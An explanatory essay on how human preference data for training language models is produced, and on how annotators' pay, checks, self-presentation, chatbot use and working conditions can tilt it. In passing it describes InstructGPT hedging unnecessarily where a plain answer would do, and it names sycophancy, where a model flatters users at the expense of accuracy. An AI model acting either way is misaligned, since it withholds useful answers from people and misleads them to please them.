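# Annotator motivations and self-presentation in preference data for language models

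## How preference data is made and how annotators' motives can enter it

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This gives it a lot of knowledge but no particular habit of answering questions well. Developers then train it further, partly using preference data, which people called annotators produce by reading two or more of the model's answers and recording which one is better. The company or researcher who commissions and pays for these judgments is the requester.

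Developers usually use preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, on the annotators' choices to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model. This process treats each choice as evidence about the answers. But annotators also want to get paid, would rather not look foolish or callous, and have some idea of what their choices are for, and any of these can affect which answer they choose.

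RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it alongside training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training mostly shapes style and the preferences that are hard to state as a rule. AI models now supply some of the judgments too, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest systems is not publicly known.

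### One judgment, from prompt to trained model

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, set the pattern for the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model was made in enough detail to follow a single judgment through the process.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the annotators wrote some themselves. The model produced between four and nine answers to each prompt, and an annotator ranked them, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The annotator usually had not written the prompt, so had to guess what its writer wanted, and could not see where the answer would be used. Most comparisons had only one annotator, to limit costs.

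Other collections show annotators two answers and a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, but an early one from Anthropic had eight points and therefore no midpoint. Lambert notes that developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before they train the reward model and keep only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is only the less bad of the two.

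Next comes the reward model. Developers take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They tune that number with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator picks A. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and each can be any positive or negative number or zero. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the gap r(A) − r(B) is zero and the probability is σ(0) = 0.5. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change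 the probabilities. The gap is also the log-odds that A is picked, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of being picked to its chance of not being picked.

For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The penalty is large when the reward model scored the loser higher and close to zero when it scored the winner much higher. Reducing the total penalty over many thousands of comparisons brings the model's predicted probabilities close to the frequencies with which annotators chose each answer. The formula has no term for the annotator, so if some motive makes one kind of answer win more often, training gives that kind of answer a higher r, as if it were better.

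In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, since the reward model's scores are accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the separate reward model by defining an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the language model in training and its probability under the starting version. Developers can substitute this score for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the formula to the comparisons by adjusting the language model itself. The method uses the same data, so whatever shaped the labels still affects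 the trained model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that pooling comparisons from many annotators who differ does not recover a neutral "human preference", with or without a separate reward model.

### Who judges, and what they get from it

Crowdworkers take short tasks from an online platform and are typically paid per task. They may work for several requesters in a week and never speak to any of them.

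Contractors stay longer on one project and often work through a vendor, a data company that recruits and manages them. The InstructGPT annotators were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a vendor. They had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers, and they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Contractors stand to gain a steady income and further contracts.

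Experts such as programmers or mathematicians are paid for knowledge that other annotators lack, and they have a professional reputation to maintain. Lambert reports that requesters who want judgments on mathematics or code have to book these experts weeks ahead.

Volunteers are unpaid. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. In return, they can use the models and slightly influence a public ranking.

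Ordinary users come to a chatbot for answers. Sometimes they are also asked to pick the better of two replies, or can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single reply. Some companies train models on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models.

According to Lambert, the preference datasets for the most popular models come from professional workforces. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Even a smaller vendor contract costs around $500,000, and requesters expect to discard part of the early batches because of poor quality. So they check the work, for instance with golden questions, whose right answers they already know.

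### Incentives, self-presentation and beliefs about use

An annotator's incentives are what they gain or lose by answering one way rather than another, such as money, rejected work, a renewed contract or time saved. Someone paid a fixed sum per comparison earns more per hour by judging tone than by looking up facts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that shape preference labels, and warns that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

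Self-presentation means acting to give an observer a certain impression of oneself, as patients do when they tell the dentist how often they floss. A social desirability effect occurs when the wish for approval shifts a person's answers towards what others are likely to approve of. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of survey answers simulated by language models, defines the undesirable option as the one that risks disapproval, for example by making a person look prejudiced, selfish or unsympathetic. An annotator choosing between a blunt answer and a gentle one on a painful subject may well feel that risk if someone will see the choice.

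People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, because they want to be cooperative or would rather not seem ignorant. Survey researchers have known about these "non-attitudes" since the 1960s, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contains them too. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically, but an eight-point scale without a midpoint gives annotators no such option.

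A belief about use is what an annotator thinks the judgments will be used for and whom they will affect. Staff appraisals are a familiar example. Jawahar and Williams pooled 22 studies with 57,775 people and found that performance ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when used for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, than when used for research or staff development. The gap between administrative and research ratings was wider when practising managers rated their real subordinates.

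Annotators often have to decide for themselves how an output will be used. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked theirs to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the outputs would be used. Two careful annotators could have given opposite answers because they imagined different readers.

These influences are hard to separate in practice. A manager who knows that a low mark will cost a colleague a raise also has to face that colleague the next morning, so the appraisal result probably reflects a belief about how the rating will be used, an incentive, and some self-presentation. The same is true of annotation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they trained on depended on the instructions, on who gave them, and on the work being paid. Measuring how much each of these mattered would require varying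 one while holding the others constant.

### Why more labels do not remove a shared tilt

The standard hope is that these effects average out over many labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual formal model, which treats each label as a sample from the preferences of a whole population of annotators. Individual labels may be noisy (the InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time), but a large enough sample should come close to the population's view. Whether a larger sample helps, however, depends on the kind of error.

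Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, so that r(A) = r(B) and annotators with no other motive would pick each half the time. Suppose also that A is more cautious and that all the annotators slightly prefer caution, perhaps because they feel that nobody gets into trouble for choosing the careful answer. If this preference adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A, annotators would choose A with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%, which is 12 percentage points more often than they would on quality alone.

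With 100 independent labels, the standard error of that percentage (roughly, how far a sample of this size tends to land from the long-run figure) is about 5 points. The result will usually fall between 52% and 72%, so an unlucky sample could look almost even. With 10,000 labels, the standard error drops to about 0.5 points, and the usual range narrows to between 61% and 63%. The extra labels reduce the random error but leave the 12-point tilt unchanged, so the requester becomes much more confident in a wrong number.

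If the annotators' leanings are the same size but independent and centred on zero, they mostly cancel out. Suppose half the annotators lean by 0.5 towards caution and pick A 62% of the time, while the other half lean by 0.5 towards boldness and pick it 38% of the time. Together they pick A 50% of the time, which is the right answer, and the result from 10,000 labels will usually be within a percentage point of that. When A really is better, errors of this kind shrink its lead but don't reverse it. If A should win 73% of the time, the same mixture of leanings lowers that to 72%, and if a fifth of all labels were coin flips, it would fall to about 68%.

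In public opinion research, a large sample can be less accurate than a small one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had a median of 2,700 and an average error of 14%. The error came from who took part, not from their motives, but adding respondents helped no more than it does when motives are the problem.

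A motive can shift preference data even if only some annotators have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They had annotators under prolonged stress in mind, but the algebra is the same for any cause. The shift in the pooled data is the fraction of labels affected times the size of their shift, so if a quarter of the annotators have the 12-point tilt, the pooled data tilts by 3 points. A reward model that fits this data exactly will score the favoured answer about 0.12 higher.

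They next derive the effect on the language model. At the ideal end point of training, a false gap in reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the gap is 0.5, as in the worked example, and λ is set at 0.25 for illustration, the odds rise about sevenfold. A language model that previously gave the cautious and the bold answer equally often would then give the cautious one 88% of the time, although only 62% of the labels favoured it. This derivation rests on idealised assumptions, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the stress effect itself as a hypothesis. The size of such effects in real systems has yet to be measured.

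InstructGPT tended to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Annotators may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, later raised a similar concern.

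Even so, Ghafouri and colleagues think averaging works reasonably well when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it and use an interface that records those views without distortion. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. Judgments about harm, politics or emotional support are less likely to, and the answers being compared are often close enough that a small influence can determine which one an annotator chooses.

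Checking whether annotators agree also won't reveal a bias they share. In the worked example, two annotators without the motive would agree half the time by chance, while two who both have it would agree 53% of the time. A requester who pays for agreement therefore slightly rewards the bias.

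## Paying and checking annotators: bonuses and questions with known answers

Requesters might prefer to pay for care if paying for agreement rewards a shared bias, but they can't easily tell which annotators were careful. Reading two long answers and checking their claims takes time, yet the resulting label looks the same as one from somebody who clicked at random. A requester can check a photograph's label against the object in the picture, but often can't check a choice between two chatbot answers this way, because careful people may prefer different ones. Requesters also can't learn much about any one annotator from the finished model's performance, because training combines that person's labels with many other people's and often with labels from AI models.

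Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work whose quality it can't observe directly. Two related studies applied the idea to preference data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared ways of monitoring annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, developed a way to choose golden questions and tried them on paid annotators.

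### Estimating how often an annotator is careful

*How Humans Help LLMs* starts from a model in which the annotator is careful on each pair of answers with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful annotator picks answer A with probability p, the share of the population that prefers A. The chance of picking A is therefore ηp + (1 − η)/2. If 90% of people prefer A and an annotator is careful on 60% of items, the annotator picks A 74% of the time.

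In this model, annotators differ only in how much care they take, and carelessness pulls every result towards an even split. The model does not allow for annotators who lean towards caution or towards what they think the requester wants.

The usual check is to have an expert relabel some of an annotator's work and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues calculated how many items this takes to tell an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful less often. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 items, because most of the pairs were close calls. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would need to recheck a few hundred each week. The company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, though their work would also need checking.

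Their alternative is to show an annotator some pairs twice. The chance that the two labels match is 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where η is the share of the time the annotator is careful and δ is the share of items on which even a careful annotator's second label is effectively a guess. If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful gives matching labels 95% of the time, one who is careful half the time does so about 73% of the time, and one who never reads the answers does so 50% of the time. This check needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. In simulations it usually needed fewer items than expert checks, and its advantage was largest on the dataset with the most close calls.

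Liu and colleagues tested it only on existing datasets and simulated annotators, though. An annotator who always picked the longer answer would match perfectly without reading either one. Real people can also pass attention checks and still contradict themselves, as happened in PRISM, a dataset that a later section describes.

### What a bonus has to cover

Requesters who can check annotators' work can tie pay to the result. The simplest contract pays everyone a base amount and adds a bonus for those who pass the check. Annotators know these terms before they decide how hard to work.

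Suppose that working carefully through a batch costs an annotator $2 in time and effort, and raises the chance of passing the known-answer questions and earning the bonus from 0.6 to 0.9. With a bonus of B dollars, care adds 0.3 × B to expected earnings, which is more than $2 only if B is more than 2/0.3, or about $6.67. With a $5 bonus, a careful annotator expects $4.50 − $2 = $2.50 after effort, while a careless one expects $3. With a $7 bonus, the careful annotator expects $4.30 and the careless one $4.20. Base pay doesn't affect the comparison because both receive it.

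A check that catches more careless work reduces the bonus needed. If careless work passed only 30% of the time, any bonus above $3.33 would be enough. The annotators in both studies are risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, so they would need somewhat more than these figures. For contractors, losing access to future work can have the same effect as losing a bonus.

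### Why extra checks help less than expected

The example allows only two levels of effort. Real annotators can vary their effort by small amounts, which changes what a longer test can achieve.

If an annotator's quality is fixed and comfortably above the pass mark, the chance that they fail by bad luck falls exponentially as the number of golden questions grows. If that chance is 1% with 100 questions, it will be about one in 100 million with 400.

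When annotators can choose how much effort to make, a longer test lets them work closer to the pass mark. It measures quality more precisely, so anyone well above the mark is almost certain of the bonus and can make less effort with little risk. Their best choice is to keep reducing effort until the savings no longer make up for the growing risk of failing. This leaves them just above the pass mark, by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log n / n) for a test of n questions, and they will occasionally fail by bad luck.

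Liu and colleagues proved that, when the requester sets the terms so that the annotator chooses the intended level of care, the annotator's chance of failing shrinks at the rate 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. The rate doesn't give the actual chance, but it implies that going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the chance by a factor of about 2.3, and going from 100 to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about 14. The gap between what the requester achieves and what it could achieve if it saw effort directly shrinks at the same rate, because risk-averse annotators want compensation for the chance of an undeserved failure.

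Longer tests help, but much less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Paying in proportion to the share of checks passed works better. The shortfall then falls as 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. *How Humans Help LLMs* includes a proof that no contract can improve on that rate. But proportional pay gives the requester less control over the quality annotators settle on. The shortfall would fall exponentially if annotators could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, but Liu and colleagues regard that restriction as unnatural.

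### Golden questions against standard attention checks

All this assumes that the checks measure care, which requires golden questions with answers that nearly every careful person would give. If careful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer is not evidence of low effort, and the bonus depends on chance. The golden questions must also look like ordinary items. Otherwise, an annotator who spots them can read them closely, click through everything else and still collect the bonus.

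To find suitable pairs, Liu and colleagues picked those for which an existing reward model's predicted preference was furthest from 50%. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They recommend using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, and having experts remove bad ones. The expert review is important because an answer key built this way can reproduce any bias the reward model learned from earlier annotators.

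The standard alternative is an attention check, which tests only whether a person is reading, for instance by telling them to tick "disagree". Liu and colleagues compared attention checks with golden questions using 90 people from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Each person saw nine pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about potentially harmful requests, and had to pick the safer response in each. Seven pairs were ordinary items with fairly clear answers, and two were checks. For 45 people, the checks were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right.

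| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, both checks right | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, at least one check wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated the better annotators from the worse ones more clearly. But with seven ordinary pairs, one answer changes a person's score by 14 points. The difference between the two gaps is less than a third of an answer per person, and with 45 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. Because all 90 people could earn the bonus, the experiment also can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

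One of the instructed checks used a request for ways to make an ex feel bad on social media, with an added line telling annotators to select the response that explained how. Annotators who missed that line but did the job properly by picking the safer answer failed the check.

### When guessing the expected answer pays

The annotators in these models decide how careful to be. Real annotators can also give answers they don't believe, and a bonus for matching someone else's label may give them a reason to do so.

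The agreement formula in *How Humans Help LLMs* can show how strong that reason is. For example, an expert might pick a gentle answer over a blunt one 90% of the time, while people who share the annotator's outlook pick it only 30% of the time. An annotator who reads carefully and answers honestly would then match the expert 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), compared with 50% for flipping a coin and 90% for always picking the gentle answer. On this pair, an honest, careful annotator would expect to earn less than one who doesn't read at all, and one who guesses the expert's taste would expect to earn the most. Liu and colleagues allow for such pairs in their mathematics but think it unlikely that an annotator and an expert would disagree on most items. That is probably true, but annotators still have an incentive to conform on the items where they and the expert do disagree.

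The same thing happens if the answer key is the answer most other annotators chose. Anyone who can predict that answer does better by giving it, so minority views become rarer in the data than they are among the annotators.

Trying to guess the expected answer is mostly harmless for an arithmetic question, because that answer is usually right and the annotator will end up doing the sum to find it. Guessing matters much more when the question is whether an answer about assisted dying is respectful enough, because the expected answer is then whatever the annotator thinks the requester approves of. Annotators who read the same instructions will tend to guess alike, which biases their labels in the same direction. Neither of the two studies measured how often this happens, so for now the only evidence for it is that annotators have an incentive to guess.

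One reply is that requesters can confine the checks to clear-cut items, as Liu and colleagues recommend anyway. Even subjective tasks can include such items. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers matched quotations about vaccination to themes, and the researchers took their four test questions from items with very high agreement. In one, the speaker recalls that a $100 payment for the vaccine came in handy, so someone could choose the right label, "Support Incentives", whatever they thought of vaccines.

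I think this reply removes much of the problem, but it conflicts with the requirement that golden questions look like ordinary ones. An annotator who can't tell which items count has a reason to give the expected answer on all of them, including the contested ones. If the requester announced that only clear-cut items count, annotators would lose the reason to guess on contested items, but also the financial reason to read them carefully.

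### Handing the task to a chatbot

An annotator can also pass the checks by giving the work to a chatbot. If, in the earlier example, this takes 20 cents' worth of effort and passes as often as careful work does, an annotator offered the $7 bonus expects $6.10, against $4.30 for doing the work properly. Golden questions may be a weak defence, since the pairs on which a reward model is most certain are probably easy for a chatbot too. Attention checks are no better, since language models can answer the typical ones, arguably better than people can (Xu and Malkin, 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*).

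The first measurements of chatbot use by crowdworkers came from writing tasks. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from 44 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT's release from summaries ChatGPT wrote, and estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the new summaries.

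In a follow-up study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used chatbots to write their summaries. In a second experiment with 720 workers, asking people not to use chatbots and showing the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The chatbot summaries resembled one another more than the human ones did, but they also kept more of the essential keywords, so a requester who paid for quality alone would have rewarded them.

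Summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so these rates may not apply to picking the better of two answers. Later work covers a wider range of tasks. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. This difference helps explain why surveys that count workers who have ever used a chatbot produce much higher numbers. In one survey reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific participants said they had used language models in some of their survey work.

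The 1% figure could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. And it comes from research studies, which may differ from commercial annotation projects.

Rates of suspected AI use differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and found signs of chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although they required an approval rate above 98% on both. They could not confirm individual cases with certainty. Fully automated participants seem to be rarer. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reported that a comparison of 5,200 participants on ten platforms detected AI agents at rates of 1% or less everywhere except Mechanical Turk, where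 the rate was 16%, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific ran that comparison itself and has an interest in the result.

In the ChatGPT histories, people often asked for help with the kinds of questions used to collect preference data. Among the assisted submissions, 53% involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved subjective matters such as attitudes, preferences or evaluations. Requesters approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. Where the instructions had visibly banned AI, 60 assisted submissions had a payment decision, and requesters paid for all of them. Prolific's detector for chatbot text covers only open-ended questions, so it would miss a chatbot's choice between A and B.

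How much chatbot use damages data sold as human depends mainly on the share of labels affected. If a chatbot always picked A where people would split evenly, A's share of the labels would rise by half a percentage point if 1% of them came from the chatbot, and by 20 points if 40% did. Workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to get the same answer, so this is another bias they share. The average rate of chatbot use can also mislead, because a few workers may account for most of it. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and a preference dataset may depend on only a few dozen annotators. If one of 40 equally productive annotators uses a chatbot for every label, 2.5% of the labels come from a machine.

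Copying from a chatbot is difficult to detect in multiple-choice labels because there is no text to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a score that needs no answer key. The requester has language models label the same items, then measures how much workers' answers agree with one another beyond what the machine labels would predict. Workers who only copy a chatbot therefore score poorly. As with other agreement checks, though, a bias that human annotators share would probably raise their scores.

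## Contractors and experts in the annotation industry of 2025 and 2026

Crowdworkers took part in the experiments on bonuses and chatbot use. Developers of the leading models rely more on contractors and experts, who can lose much of their income when a project ends. Journalists and a union have documented their working conditions in some detail, but hardly anyone has measured how those conditions affect the labels.

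### The vendors and the people they hire

Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier and similar vendors act as middlemen for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

Outlier belongs to Scale AI, which claims a pool of more than 700,000 people with university degrees. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that Google stopped working with Scale after Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Surge AI advertises experts including Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI to interview engineers, and moved into training data because developers kept asking it for experts. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States.

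GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employs annotators for Google's AI products, some directly and some through staffing agencies. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) put their number at about 1,400, down from 1,800 a few months earlier. A union organiser estimated that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

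Much of what is publicly known about expert work comes from a 2026 feature in The Verge, for which the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese translation of the feature. Most of the workers asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One, Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT before Mercor recruited her to help train a model. In Europe, the researcher Ter Hoeven and her team surveyed more than 5,000 people by posting a short questionnaire as a paid task on several platforms. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that many respondents were highly educated but had difficulty getting ordinary jobs, for instance because they were migrants or cared for relatives.

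A vendor may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with US or European accounts hire someone elsewhere, usually in a poorer country, and split the wage. A developer that pays for the preferences of American annotators may therefore get the preferences of people in other countries.

### From rating answers to writing criteria

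For several years, annotators typically rated or compared a chatbot's answers. According to Dzieza, developers then began to worry that this produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for real work. Programming was an exception because a computer can test code by running it. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers began paying experts to write tests for them.

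An expert might write a difficult request, the ideal answer to it and a rubric, which is a detailed list of what a good answer must contain. Other workers grade the rubric or use it to grade a model's answers. In some projects, workers write only requests that make the model fail. In others, lawyers or bankers spend days playing the staff of an imaginary company and producing its emails, minutes and forecasts. Another team uses these documents to test a model in a realistic office setting.

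A rubric leaves graders less room for personal taste, but it extends the influence of whoever wrote it. Suppose an accountant writes a ten-point rubric for answers to a tax question, with one point for recommending an accountant. Every answer without that advice loses a point, whoever grades it. If the accountant had only compared two answers, the same preference would have affected one label. A second expert reviewing the rubric might remove the criterion, but another accountant might share the preference and keep it.

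Developers still buy ordinary judgments. Katya's second project for Mercor was to assess real users' conversations with a chatbot, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

### What the work pays

Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks vendors' advertised rates, and on 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour both for mathematics and science and for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). In law, medicine and finance, vendors' medians ranged from $24 to $300. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) cites a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour. In Fast Company Middle East, Mercor gave its average as more than $85 an hour.

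The largest recent survey of US workers found much lower pay. The Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity ran it themselves between April and July 2025 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They surveyed 160 people employed by 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released the results that September.

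| Workers | Hourly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers of all kinds, 2025 | Median $15 | Survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Google's annotators at GlobalLogic, 2025 | From $16, or $20 and up for "super raters", who usually have higher degrees | Reporting by Fraizer |
| Mercor's experts, 2025 | Average above $85 | Company figure in Fast Company Middle East |
| Maths and science experts in the US, December 2026 | Median $90 | Advertised rates from AITraining.jobs |

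The union has an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and it found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably reached more of the dissatisfied workers. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results. So the survey's percentages aren't reliable estimates for everyone who produces preference data, although its pay figure is close to what Fraizer reported for GlobalLogic.

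High hourly rates don't necessarily mean high earnings. Mercor said it had more than 30,000 experts signed up and paid them more than $1.5 million a day in total. At $85 an hour, that averages about 35 minutes of paid work per person per day, so many must have had little or none. Preparation may also go unpaid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a contractor called John described 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months, an effective rate of $11.25 an hour.

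### Time limits and monitoring

Many annotators say they don't get enough time for careful comparisons. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers whose employer sets an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that time limits got tighter as a project went on, while the requirements grew and the pay fell. One retail expert's limit dropped from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help.

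That software, Insightful, records what Mercor's contractors do on their computers. Chris, a television writer, said it timed his work to the second and could classify some of that time as unproductive, which might reduce his pay. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. This seems a poor way to supervise someone comparing two long answers, since careful reading involves no typing.

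Chris was afraid of losing his place, so he switched off the timer while he read instructions. He also switched it off whenever he ran over the limit, and finished the work unpaid. If many people do this, the recorded times will be too short, and managers who use them to set the next limit will set it too low.

The vendors say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop cheating, meaning the use of AI. They sell human judgment, and the retail expert's account suggests their worry about AI use is reasonable, though it was the deadline that drove her to use chatbots.

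Everyone on a project usually works under the same time limit, so if hurried annotators tend to choose the longer or more confident answer, many of them will do so at the same time.

### Unclear scoring and sudden dismissal

Annotators often don't know how vendors score them. Dzieza, quoted in Longreads, refers to each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Business Insider found Scale AI project files open to the public in 2025. They included lists that labelled workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" and noted some mistaken bans. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, spoke to four contractors at Uber's new AI-training business. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs but complained of chaotic scheduling and unexplained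 dismissals.

Fraizer reported that content moderators at GlobalLogic had to be 97% accurate. That may be achievable when the rules are clear. It would be a strange target for preference judgments, since even InstructGPT's screened annotators often disagreed on them, and annotators would have to learn the reviewer's taste to meet it.

Work can also disappear without warning. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. On her next project, managers announced new tasks in a chat channel and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Workers at GlobalLogic sometimes learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning.

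Complaining carried risks too. In January 2025 Ricardo Levario, who led a team of annotators, and other union members circulated a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours. It dismissed Levario in February after he complained to Hitachi. A filing reported by Fortune (2025) accuses the company of illegally silencing workers. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that Hitachi was the employer and responsible for working conditions.

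People in this position have good reason to give the answer they think a reviewer wants and to keep quiet about bad instructions. GlobalLogic also stopped its content moderators from asking one another too many questions. A rule like that could make annotators' mistakes more independent, because they can't agree on a convention, but it also leaves them guessing.

### Not knowing the client or the purpose

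Managers on Katya's projects referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or why. Dzieza found that projects have code names and that contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from telling even their colleagues. Some annotators give a project a second code name so they can discuss it online.

What counts as a good answer can depend on the client's purpose. Many of the conversations that Katya assessed seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A slow, encouraging tone might be best for a language tutor but irritating in a general assistant, and she had to judge the tone without knowing which the client was building.

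Secrecy about the client probably removes one source of bias, because annotators who don't know which company it is can't favour its views or punish it if they dislike it. They can still try to please the vendor, which decides whether they get more work.

### Spam in a Scale AI project

Close supervision is partly meant to prevent spam. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale AI ran a project called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI. According to Landymore's summary, internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine describe large amounts of spam in the project, including gibberish, false information and explanations written by ChatGPT.

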